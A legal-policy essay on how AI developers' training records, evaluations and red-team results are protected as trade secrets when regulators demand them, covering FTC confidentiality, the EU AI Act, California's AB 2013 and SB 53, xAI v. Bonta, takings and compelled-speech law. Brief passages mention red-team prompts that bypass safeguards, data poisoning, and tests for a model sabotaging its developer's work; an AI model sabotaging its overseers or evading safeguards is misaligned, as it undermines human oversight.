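In the United States and the EU, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or easy to find out, has commercial value for that reason, and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The owner also has to say what the secret is. Margoni and King report that courts in several EU countries routinely reject claims as vague as "all company information". A claim to "our training process" would probably fail too, so the developer has to go through its records piece by piece.

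Filtering recipes perhaps have the best claim to trade secret protection. A recipe is the set of rules and programs that determine which web pages to collect, which to discard, and how much weight to give the rest. Competitors would want to copy a good one, and a developer can limit access to a small team. Margoni and King add that an outsider could rarely reconstruct the recipe from a list of the resulting datasets, because different filters can produce similar collections. A developer can therefore usually disclose the list without revealing the recipe.

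The data sources themselves have a weaker claim to trade secret protection. Margoni and King doubt that collections such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of public web pages, could qualify. Medical images that the developer paid specialists to label might qualify, and so might logs of its users' conversations, if it restricted access to them. American courts also accept that a combination of public elements can be a trade secret, so a complete list showing the share of each source might qualify even if most of the sources on it don't. In March 2026 a federal judge agreed that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's claim too abstract, as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic explain in *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

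If the inventory lists a library of pirated books, secrecy benefits the developer mainly by helping it avoid lawsuits, which is probably not the kind of commercial value that the legal definition of a trade secret requires.

Training settings are also strong candidates. They include how much each step changes the model, the order of the training data, and what engineers do when a run becomes unstable. A rival could save months by copying them. Logs of failed runs can be just as valuable, because most US states also protect knowledge of what doesn't work. But some settings are harder to keep secret. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that people who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can sometimes work out its size and details of its architecture. If ordinary customers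 can lawfully do the same, the developer will struggle to call those details secret.

A private set of evaluation questions can qualify as a trade secret because publication would destroy its value. Later models might train on the answers, and the developer would have to pay for new questions. Questions from a public benchmark can't qualify because they are already public. Red-team prompts that get past the safeguards are a harder case. They may be worth more to criminals than to competitors, so public safety is a better reason to restrict them than trade secrecy.

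Evaluation results usually have the weakest claim to trade-secret protection. In the earlier hospital test example, a competitor would learn little from the 31 successful attempts, though customers might learn a lot. Trade-secret law is not meant to protect developers from bad publicity. A detailed table of which safeguard stopped which attack has a stronger claim, because a rival could use it to improve its own model.

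### What US officials must keep confidential

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–2* requires the FTC to appoint a custodian for the records it collects with a civil investigative demand (CID). Unless the company consents, only authorised FTC staff may examine them, though the agency's rules also allow access for outside experts who agree in writing to keep them secret. When the case ends, or if the FTC doesn't bring one within a reasonable time, the company can ask for its material back. The right to get digital files back is of little use, however, because the FTC may keep the copies it made for its own use.

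Records from a CID are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Special reports under section 6(b) have somewhat less protection, and the company has to mark them confidential. If the FTC decides that a marked document contains no trade secret or confidential commercial information, it must give the company at least 10 days' notice before releasing the document, and the company can ask a federal court to block the release.

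Other agencies rely mainly on Exemption 4 of FOIA, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show Substantial Competitive Harm* (2019) reports that appeals courts for decades required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual stores received in food stamps. Information is now confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy, according to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

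That decision helps developers most with evaluation results. A failing score may not be a trade secret, but it is probably commercial information that the company keeps private. Harm still matters, because since 2016 agencies have had to foresee some harm from releasing a record before they can withhold it under most exemptions. The Second Circuit held in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests.

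The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act permits an agency to withhold a record but doesn't oblige it to. Chrysler had given a defence agency reports on its workforce, as federal contractors had to. In May 1975 the agency told Chrysler that third parties had requested the reports on its plant in Newark, Delaware. Chrysler objected, but the agency decided to release them, and Chrysler sued on the day the reports were due to be released.

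Chrysler relied partly on the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and other business information without legal authority. The Court held that a company can't sue under that criminal law or under FOIA. But it can ask a court to review the agency's decision to release the information as administrative action, which is unlawful if the Act forbids the release. The D.C. Circuit later held that the Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4, so an agency usually can't choose to release exempt commercial information unless another law authorises it.

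A lawsuit of this kind is useful only if the company learns about the release in time, so a 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify companies before releasing information that may be commercially sensitive. The order does not protect against an official secretly emailing a document to a reporter.

### How the records can still travel

The FTC's custodian can give copies of a company's records to federal and state law-enforcement agencies if an official certifies that the agency will keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. Foreign agencies can also receive them, under stricter conditions. The statute doesn't require the FTC to tell the company when it shares them. One of the states suing OpenAI could therefore ask for records that OpenAI gave the FTC, and OpenAI might learn of it only when the state used them.

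Congress is a bigger gap, because the statute does not prevent the FTC from giving records to either house or to any committee. The agency must notify the company immediately when Congress asks for information the company marked confidential, but the company has no right to block the request. In *Exxon v. FTC* (1978), the D.C. Circuit said that judges must presume committees will handle such material responsibly. If a committee doesn't, the company has almost no remedy, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in a hearing. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, and put them in a subcommittee's record.

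The FTC can also use the records as evidence in court or before its own administrative judge. The company can ask to keep them secret, but it has to justify the request for each document. In the FTC's own proceedings, it must show that publication would probably cause a clearly defined, serious injury. Federal judges presume that the public may see evidence, but they often seal real trade secrets, so a filtering recipe would probably stay private. The evaluation behind the release decision, item (d), would be much harder to seal if the case were about its results.

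### The rules written for AI

The EU AI Act's Article 78 goes further than the FTC's statute in limiting what officials collect and keep. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their task, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it. The confidentiality duty also binds anyone else involved in applying the Act, which should include outside experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with foreign regulators only under agreements that guarantee adequate secrecy. People can request documents from the Commission under the EU's access law, which has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations.

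The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret. But they don't have to send the state the unredacted text, so an official who suspects a developer of redacting a paragraph because it is embarrassing would need some other power, such as the attorney general's subpoena, to check.

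Incident reports and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models are exempt from California's public-records law. The state may still share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before doing so, but it can decide that other concerns matter more.

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would fix the main weakness in SB 53 by requiring a developer that redacts a published safety document to send the full version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its rules for verifiers are even stricter. A very large developer could impose security measures on its verifier only if they were narrowly tailored to protect secrets, and the verifier would have to report any important limit on what it saw.

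The bill would also let the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, ask the Under Secretary to review redactions that looked too broad in the published version of a verifier's report. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could privately read the unredacted report first. Journalists and researchers couldn't ask for a review, although they would probably be the first to notice a suspicious redaction.

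The bill's own FOIA exemption covers verifiers' reports and their supporting material, but not incident reports or the unredacted copies of developers' documents, which contain what the developer thought too sensitive to publish. The Commerce Department would have to rely on Exemption 4 or another general exemption to withhold those reports and copies. That would usually work for trade secrets, especially since the bill lets developers submit incident reports confidentially. It is less certain to work for a passage that a developer removed for public safety and that has little commercial value. Congress could close this gap by extending the bill's exemption to everything developers must submit under it.

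### Leaks and theft

Confidentiality rules restrict what officials can disclose, but they don't prevent hackers from stealing documents. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file documents with the SEC, and stole earnings reports before publication. Traders who received the reports made more than $4 million. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the emails of the Commerce Secretary, whose department would receive the most sensitive documents under the FRONTIER Act.

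Agencies can also disclose trade secrets by mistake. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once published information on its website that the drug maker Jerome Stevens said included its trade secrets about a thyroid medicine. The D.C. Circuit allowed the company's claim for damages to go ahead in 2005, but damages wouldn't make the information secret again.

A developer may spend more on protecting its training methods than a small state office spends on its entire computer system. Each copy sent to another agency also adds a place from which the records could be stolen. The authority can reduce the risk of theft by collecting only what it needs and by reading the most valuable records without taking them away.

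### Ways to read records without taking copies

Copies of the records are the most useful form of access for an investigator. She can search them with her own software, compare them with another company's files, show them to a colleague, and return to them a year later when a witness says something unexpected. Any other form of access makes at least one of these tasks harder.

Charnock and colleagues, writing about outside evaluators rather than regulators, list the usual precautions for on-site review: a dedicated reading room, escorts, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and a log of every file the visitor opens. These precautions make theft harder, but they add to the delay of on-site inspection and help the developer see what interests the investigator.

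A rule against copying hinders the inspector more, because she leaves with only her notes, or with nothing if the rule covers notes too. If the developer later produces a different version of a document, she may be unable to prove that it changed. A simple remedy is for the developer to give her a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that would come out different if anyone altered them. She could then check that the version produced in court is the one she read.

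Secure rooms are common in patent cases, where experts read a rival's source code on a computer with no internet connection and may print only limited extracts. This works fairly well for source code or a 30-page filtering recipe, but badly for training logs, because nobody can read hundreds of millions of lines on a screen. The investigator needs analysis software on the machine and often has to ask the developer to install it. If the authority runs the room, the developer can't watch the investigator's work, but the authority becomes responsible for protecting the material from theft.

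Having the developer run the investigator's queries, as with users' conversations, exposes the least information. But the investigator has to trust the developer's search, and she can find only what she thinks to ask about. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can process data without showing it to the person asking, could reduce the need for trust. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still handle very large computations poorly and that enclaves require all parties to be online at once.

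These drawbacks are greater when time is short. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An investigator with a similar deadline could spend much of that time arranging access. An authority that agrees to a restricted method should therefore ask for more time and keep the right to demand copies if the method fails.

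### The industry's objection

The FRONTIER Act came from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan circulated. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice, who said the draft's audits and data-sharing rules "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, replied in the same article that doing without outside verifiers would be riskier. The draft's main duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so few of the companies covered would be small start-ups.

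Regulators can reply more specifically that they already hold other industries' most valuable secrets. Drug makers give the FDA their manufacturing processes, and a separate federal law forbids FDA staff to reveal them. Few people would accept a drug company's refusal to tell the FDA how it makes a medicine on the grounds that a rival might find out.

The regulators have the better argument on whether they should see the records, but NetChoice's worry is more persuasive on how many copies they should hold. A drug's manufacturing process is of limited use without a factory and a licence to sell, whereas a competitor with enough computing power could start using a stolen training recipe almost at once, perhaps in a country beyond the reach of American courts. That risk justifies keeping recipes in a secure room, though it is a poor reason to withhold a safety score.

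### The inventory and the training logs

The developer should give the FTC the whole inventory, item (a), but could split it into two parts. The main part would list each dataset with its source, licence and date, and the FTC would receive a copy. An annex would contain the filtering rules and the exact share of each source. The FTC is investigating whether the developer misled customers about safety training, so it needs the annex mainly for the safety data, and its experts could read that part in a secure room. If the main part later had to become public, the developer could reasonably ask to black out the datasets it had commissioned, but not the name of a public web archive.

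For item (b), the narrowed request would still cover the complete logs of the stages that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. Those logs should show when each stage began and ended and whether anyone cut it short. The investigator can usually work this out without the precise settings, so the developer could supply copies with the settings removed and keep the full logs for an FTC expert to inspect on site. If the expert found that a changed setting had weakened the safety training, the FTC would need a copy of that part of the logs as evidence.

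The developer should mark its training records and internal evaluations confidential when it hands them to the FTC, because the FTC has to warn it about a request from Congress only if they are marked. The developer could also ask the FTC to delete its working copies when the case ends. The FTC could refuse, whereas the European Commission would have to delete its copies under Article 78 of the EU AI Act.

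## When the law requires publication

A developer that gives the FTC its filtering recipe still has a trade secret, because the agency must keep the recipe confidential. If a law made the developer post the recipe on its website, competitors would have it and no court could make it secret again. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, so the developer can argue that the law has taken its property.

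Requiring publication also raises a free-speech objection, because a company that has to write a statement for the public is being made to speak on a subject the government chose. Copying existing files for an investigator is hardly speech, and the First Amendment seldom limits such a demand except in cases of retaliation.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has raised both objections against a California law on training data. Its appeal is before the Ninth Circuit.

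### When publication takes property

The leading case on property concerned pesticides. A company that wanted to sell one had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit safety data, on which Monsanto said it had spent more than $23.6 million. The law came to let the EPA publish some of this data and use it to assess competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that an owner loses the property once the secret is out. Whether the government had taken it depended largely on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Congress had changed the rules twice, so the Court divided the data into three periods:

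- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law promised no secrecy. Monsanto worked in an industry that the government had long regulated, and it had no good reason to assume that officials would never use or publish the data. There was no taking.
- From then until 30 September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the law forbade the EPA to publish them or use them for a competitor without permission. Monsanto could rely on that promise, so breaking it could be a taking.
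- From 1 October 1978, the law told applicants in advance that the EPA could publish safety data and could eventually use it for competitors. Monsanto could take registration on those terms or leave it, so there was again no taking.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto couldn't get an order stopping the EPA. It had to seek compensation afterwards.

The tobacco industry did better in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required cigarette makers to report each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and the state could publish the lists if doing so might reduce health risks. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, struck the law down. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes this as the only case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

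The two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought publication would destroy the secret's entire value, which automatically makes a regulation a taking. The other would have limited that rule to land, but found that the Massachusetts law also failed the three-factor test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which considers how much value the owner loses, whether the law upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner invested, and the character of the government's action.

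A state can reply that companies choose to do business there and so accept its terms, as Monsanto did after 1978. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) suggests this argument for California. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can withhold until the seller gives up property. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about permission to sell dangerous chemicals. A state could perhaps compare the most capable AI models to those chemicals, at least when it wants safety information, but the comparison would be harder to make for a low-risk product, such as a program that draws birthday cards.

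The Ninth Circuit has been more favorable to the states. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), it upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report the reasons for price increases and lets the state publish even trade secrets when the public interest requires it. In its petition to the Supreme Court, the industry group argues that under this ruling a drug maker can never bring a takings claim (PhRMA, 2026). SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* describes the question as whether companies in "highly regulated" industries lack any reasonable expectation of keeping their secrets. In June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's views, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which opposes the Oregon law. If *Stolfi* stands, each new AI statute will make it a little harder for developers to win a takings claim, because their industry will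 be more heavily regulated.

### Models trained before the law existed

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) became law in September 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026, but it covers models released since the start of 2022. A developer that chose its training data in 2023 could not have known about the law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks this retroactive reach could strengthen a takings claim, and Hattingh agrees that a company can't go back and choose to stay out of California in 2023.

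Hattingh still doubts that xAI's expectation of secrecy was reasonable. California already makes companies disclose the chemicals in cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and there is no tradition of protecting summaries of training data, which hardly existed as a category. A company entering a new and lightly regulated industry should have expected some regulation to follow.

*Monsanto* supports this up to a point. The data from before 1972 had no protection because nobody had promised any, and California never promised xAI that it wouldn't ask about training data. But Monsanto had given its data to a federal agency to get something in return, while xAI had told no one. General trade-secret law protects companies from thieves and disloyal employees, and reading it as a promise about future legislation is a stretch. It is also a stretch to treat a company that kept its secret as if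 it had given the secret away. A pre-2024 model falls between the first two periods in *Monsanto*, and a court could reasonably rule for either side if the secret were very valuable.

For a model trained after September 2024, the claim is weaker because the developer knew the rule when it spent the money. It might still succeed, since the Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), a land case, that an owner may challenge a restriction that was already law when he acquired the property. Developers also reuse their work. If a company invented a filtering method in 2023 and used it again for a model released in 2026, a court would have to decide which date counts without guidance from *Monsanto*.

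Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting older models or letting developers redact trade secrets, as California's SB 53 does for safety documents. Musser suggests a procedure for claiming compensation. The pesticide law had one, with arbitration before any lawsuit. The lack of one in the Massachusetts tobacco law helps explain why the First Circuit struck down the whole statute.

### Three levels of review for compelled speech

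Courts ask more or less of the government depending on what it makes a business say.

The easiest test for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Under the test, a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, which in this case was preventing deception, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

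Intermediate review comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which New York had banned an electricity company from promoting the use of power. To restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product, a state must show that it has a substantial interest, that the restriction directly advances that interest, and that it goes no further than necessary. New York had a substantial interest in saving energy, but it lost because its ban also covered advertisements for efficient appliances. Courts sometimes apply this test to compelled statements that don't fit *Zauderer*.

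Strict scrutiny is the hardest standard for a law to meet, and laws seldom do. The state must have a compelling interest and use means narrowly tailored to it.

Much therefore depends on which test applies. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required licensed pregnancy centres that oppose abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice described someone else's services and abortion is plainly controversial, and found that the notice would probably fail even intermediate review. But the majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

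The Ninth Circuit went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a challenge to California's AB 587, which required large social media platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Judge Milan Smith's opinion reversed a lower court's refusal to block the law. The panel reasoned that a platform's existing rules might be commercial speech, but the state was also asking for the company's opinions on politically charged subjects, so it applied strict scrutiny.

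### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The summary must cover twelve topics, which Judge Jesus Bernal's order lists in the extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Most are plain facts: the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain and of what types, when the developer collected and first used them, and whether it bought or licensed them. The developer must also say whether they include copyrighted works, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether it used computer-generated (synthetic) data. For two topics, the developer must give something closer to a reason, explaining how the datasets serve the system's purpose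 and why it cleaned or modified them.

The law exempts some security, aircraft and national defence systems, but makes no exception for trade secrets. It doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. Sokhansanj notes that it has no penalty clause, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce it through the state's general law against unfair competition.

OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. Sokhansanj describes both as general, especially OpenAI's. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted its own limited summary the next day, saying the summary revealed no trade secrets. Such summaries are of modest use to outsiders. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. She might learn the name of a dataset and the years of collection,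 but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

### xAI v. Bonta

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI asked Bernal to stop California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, from enforcing the law while the case went on. The company argued that developers compete by finding good data their rivals aren't using, so a published summary would give those rivals a "roadmap". It also said that consumers care how a model performs and have little use for technical details about its data.

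The motion called this an outright taking, relying on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land. As a fallback, it argued that AB 2013 was a taking under the *Penn Central* factors. It also argued that the law was too vague to follow, and that it compelled speech based on content and viewpoint and so had to survive strict scrutiny.

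Bernal refused the injunction in March 2026 but sided with xAI on one preliminary point, rejecting California's argument that the company had no right to sue yet. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found a credible threat of enforcement because xAI had complied only partly and the state wouldn't promise not to enforce the law against it.

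The property claim failed for lack of detail. xAI conceded that many companies use overlapping datasets but argued that the differences matter. However, it never alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint about xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". Describing a secret in a public complaint would destroy it, but companies that sue over stolen secrets file the details under seal, and xAI can still do the same.

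On speech, Bernal started from *Stolfi*. According to PPC Land's account of the order, he read that case as applying strict review to laws that make a company address the public directly, unless the speech is commercial. He held that AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use when choosing between models. A hospital, for instance, may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI had quoted a passage about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" to show that the state wanted to influence Grok's views. The passage came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from the law or any legislator.

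He then chose intermediate review under *Central Hudson*. He said he might be inclined to find that the law met *Zauderer*, but the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. Applying *Central Hudson*, he thought it "strains credulity" to say that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Evidence might yet show that they have little value, or that the law requires more than it needs to. xAI had therefore shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, but to get an injunction it had to show that it was likely to win.

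The vagueness claim did not persuade Bernal either. xAI said it didn't know what "dataset" meant, but Bernal observed that the company had used the word throughout its complaint without difficulty.

xAI's two main arguments pull against each other. If the law is satisfied by a page as general as OpenAI's, the company loses no secret worth paying for, but California will struggle to show that the page helps anyone choose a chatbot. If the law requires enough detail to be useful, the speech argument weakens and the property argument improves. California has the same difficulty in reverse, and it could ease it by saying what level of detail it expects.

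### The appeal

xAI's brief to the Ninth Circuit would confine commercial speech to speech that does no more than propose a sale. That would exclude AB 2013, since no company posts a list of datasets to close a deal. xAI also says that it has no economic motive to publish the information, that *Stolfi* concerned reports to a state agency, and that *X Corp.* is the better comparison.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief on California's side with 28 scholars and civil society groups, answers these points in turn. The Supreme Court said commercial speech is "usually defined" that way, and xAI's quotation left out "usually". Tobacco companies have no economic motive to print health warnings either. At the February hearing, xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they argued that it was secret, which makes it hard to deny that a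 summary resembles an ingredient label.

The group is probably also right that Bernal applied too strict a test. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a rule requiring phone shops to warn customers about radiation exposure, and held that *Zauderer* applies even when a state isn't trying to prevent deception. Under that precedent, California should win more easily on appeal than it did before Bernal.

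The comparison with *X Corp.* is closer than the group allows. The group says that nobody argues about why developers clean data, which is true for duplicates and spam. But a developer might remove certain newspapers because it thought they made its model too left-wing or too right-wing. A law requiring it to publish that purpose would make it give an editorial opinion on a contested subject, much as AB 587 did. A court could fix this by striking the two questions about purpose and leaving the factual ones.

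California's brief relies on an "important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that accurate information about products serves the First Amendment, and that courts should therefore review disclosure laws leniently.

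The Ninth Circuit heard the argument on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. The judges could agree that xAI's evidence was too thin and send the case back for trial. Their reasoning matters more widely than the result because other AI disclosure laws would face the same test.

### The European summary and the federal bill

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content. The deadlines and fines are the same as for the provider's other duties under the Act.

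The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025, so a provider has much less reason than xAI to complain of vagueness. The provider names the large public datasets it used and describes its web crawlers and when they ran. It must list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, by amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer. That is more specific than anything AB 2013 expressly requires, and the illustrator could at least check whether her gallery's website is on the list.

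The template requires far less information about privately licensed data, where a developer is most likely to have real secrets. Developers can also report the size of their data in broad ranges. The top range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so it doesn't distinguish one very large model from another.

A European company can't invoke the Takings Clause. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, including intellectual property, but lets the law regulate its use in the general interest. The EU's trade-secrets directive also allows laws that require publication for public-interest reasons. A challenger would have to show that the summary is disproportionate, and the lenient treatment of licensed data makes that harder.

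In the US Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) revives a bill of the same name from December 2023. The 2023 version would have required the FTC to set standards for what developers of widely used models must publish, including the sources of their training data and the model's performance in evaluations. Courts would be less likely to block such a federal law on property grounds than a state law, because under *Monsanto*, companies with a claim against the federal government generally have to seek compensation afterwards. The federal law would face the same speech objections as a state law, and these would depend heavily on what the FTC required.

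### A dataset list, a test score and an opinion

Suppose a legislature wanted the developer in the example demand to publish parts of what it gave the authority, and wrote three requirements.

The first is a list of the datasets in item (a), the inventory. This is factual, and a court that followed Bernal or the Ninth Circuit's older cases would probably uphold it. The legal risk depends on how much detail the law requires. Naming a public web archive takes nothing of value, but having to publish the exact share of every source, for a model trained before the law passed, would give the developer about as good a takings claim as an AI company is likely to have. Detail also creates a security risk. Hattingh points out that researchers can use information about sources to judge whether someone might have poisoned the data, meaning planted material that makes a model misbehave. Musser points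 out that attackers can use the same information to decide where to plant it. A list of broad sources with the collection dates helps the researchers without helping attackers much, particularly if the developer publishes it after collection has ended.

The second requirement is to publish a test score from item (d), the release evaluation, such as the hospital test's 31 successes in 200 attempts. A count is factual and unlikely to be a trade secret. The developer might object that the number misleads because the testers were experts or the developer has since fixed the weakness. Under *Zauderer*, that objection is weak as long as the law lets the developer add its own explanation.

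A developer's First Amendment objection is stronger if the law dictates what a test score means. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked a compulsory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators disagreed with the one international agency that considered it a probable cause of cancer. Researchers similarly disagree about what many AI tests measure, so a law that required developers to publish a score of "31 out of 200" would be easy to defend in court, but one that required the label "unsafe for hospitals" might not be.

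The third requirement is that a company state its own opinion of the risk, such as that its model poses a moderate danger of catastrophic harm. This requirement is the most vulnerable to legal challenge, and a recent decision has made it more so. On 9 November 2026, nine days before the xAI argument, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that companies must still disclose greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But the court held that the state probably can't make them report the indirect emissions of their suppliers and customers, or publish reports every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change.

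A compulsory report on a model's risks looks much like a compulsory report on climate risks. In both, a company must make predictions about a politically contested subject. SB 53 may be open to legal challenge because it requires the larger developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. California could answer that AI catastrophes are a more direct danger to the public than a company's climate-related losses, and that SB 53 concerns the developer's own product. Those are decent arguments that the law would survive a demanding test, but they may not persuade a court to apply an easier one.

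Securities law is a counterexample. For decades, companies that sell shares to the public have had to describe their risks, as Anthropic has just done in its IPO filing. Courts have generally tolerated this requirement as part of regulating the sale of securities, but only within limits. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit held that the government couldn't make companies declare that their products had not been found "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

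A legislature that wants to inform the public about a model's risks can largely do so by requiring the developer to publish facts. These could include the danger threshold the developer set for itself, the date the model crossed it, and the release date. Anyone could then draw the obvious conclusion without the company having to state it. If officials also want the company's candid opinion, they should ask for it in confidence. In its petition, PhRMA objects that under *Stolfi*, reports to the government about specific products receive only intermediate review, a rule that would help a regulator defend such a request.

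## Does compelled disclosure discourage internal testing?

Critics of compulsory disclosure have a practical argument as well as legal ones. If a company expects regulators and courts to read its test results, they say, it will run fewer tests, and a law meant to make AI safer will make it more dangerous. The argument has five steps:

1. Testing a model produces records that could damage the company.
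2. If the law can force the company to disclose those records, it can expect to pay more in fines and damages.
3. The company can avoid this by testing less or by writing less down.
4. It will do so.
5. The models it releases will be more dangerous as a result.

The harm from compelled disclosure depends on how the company reacts. If it cancels a test, nobody learns about any fault the test would have found. If it runs the test but describes the result vaguely, its engineers may still repair the fault, but investigators and later hires will struggle to work out what happened. If it only stops publishing its results, it still has them, and an authority can demand them. Outsiders mostly see what a company publishes, so they can easily mistake less publication for less testing.

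### Objections to each step

Test records can help a company as well as hurt it. A developer that looked hard for a fault and didn't find one can show that it took care. Skipping the test doesn't get rid of all the evidence, because customers complain, outsiders test the model once it is on sale, and victims have their own logs. But internal tests can prove that managers knew about a danger before the release, which outside evidence rarely can. Juries can hold that knowledge against a company. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of a young woman who said that using Instagram and YouTube throughout her childhood had made her anxious and depressed. The jurors voted 10–2 that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

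A regulator's demand may add less to a company's liability than it seems. People who sue in the United States can already get evaluations through discovery, and an agency like the FTC can't freely share what it collects with them. The demand does expose the company to the agency's own penalties, and it makes lawsuits more likely if the agency later describes the documents in a public complaint. It probably makes more difference in Europe, where people who sue a company generally have weaker rights to see its files.

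Developers also need many of the test results themselves. Managers can't decide whether a model is good enough to sell without testing it, and hundreds of people can't prepare a release together without written records. A developer will therefore keep testing whether its model writes correct code, whatever the law says about disclosure. It can more easily skip tests for rare dangers, such as whether the model would sabotage its own developer's work, because few customers ask about them.

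The law can make some of those tests compulsory. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by red-teaming. But it is harder to ensure that the tests are thorough. A developer could give its red team three days and an easy list of attacks and still truthfully say it had tested the model.

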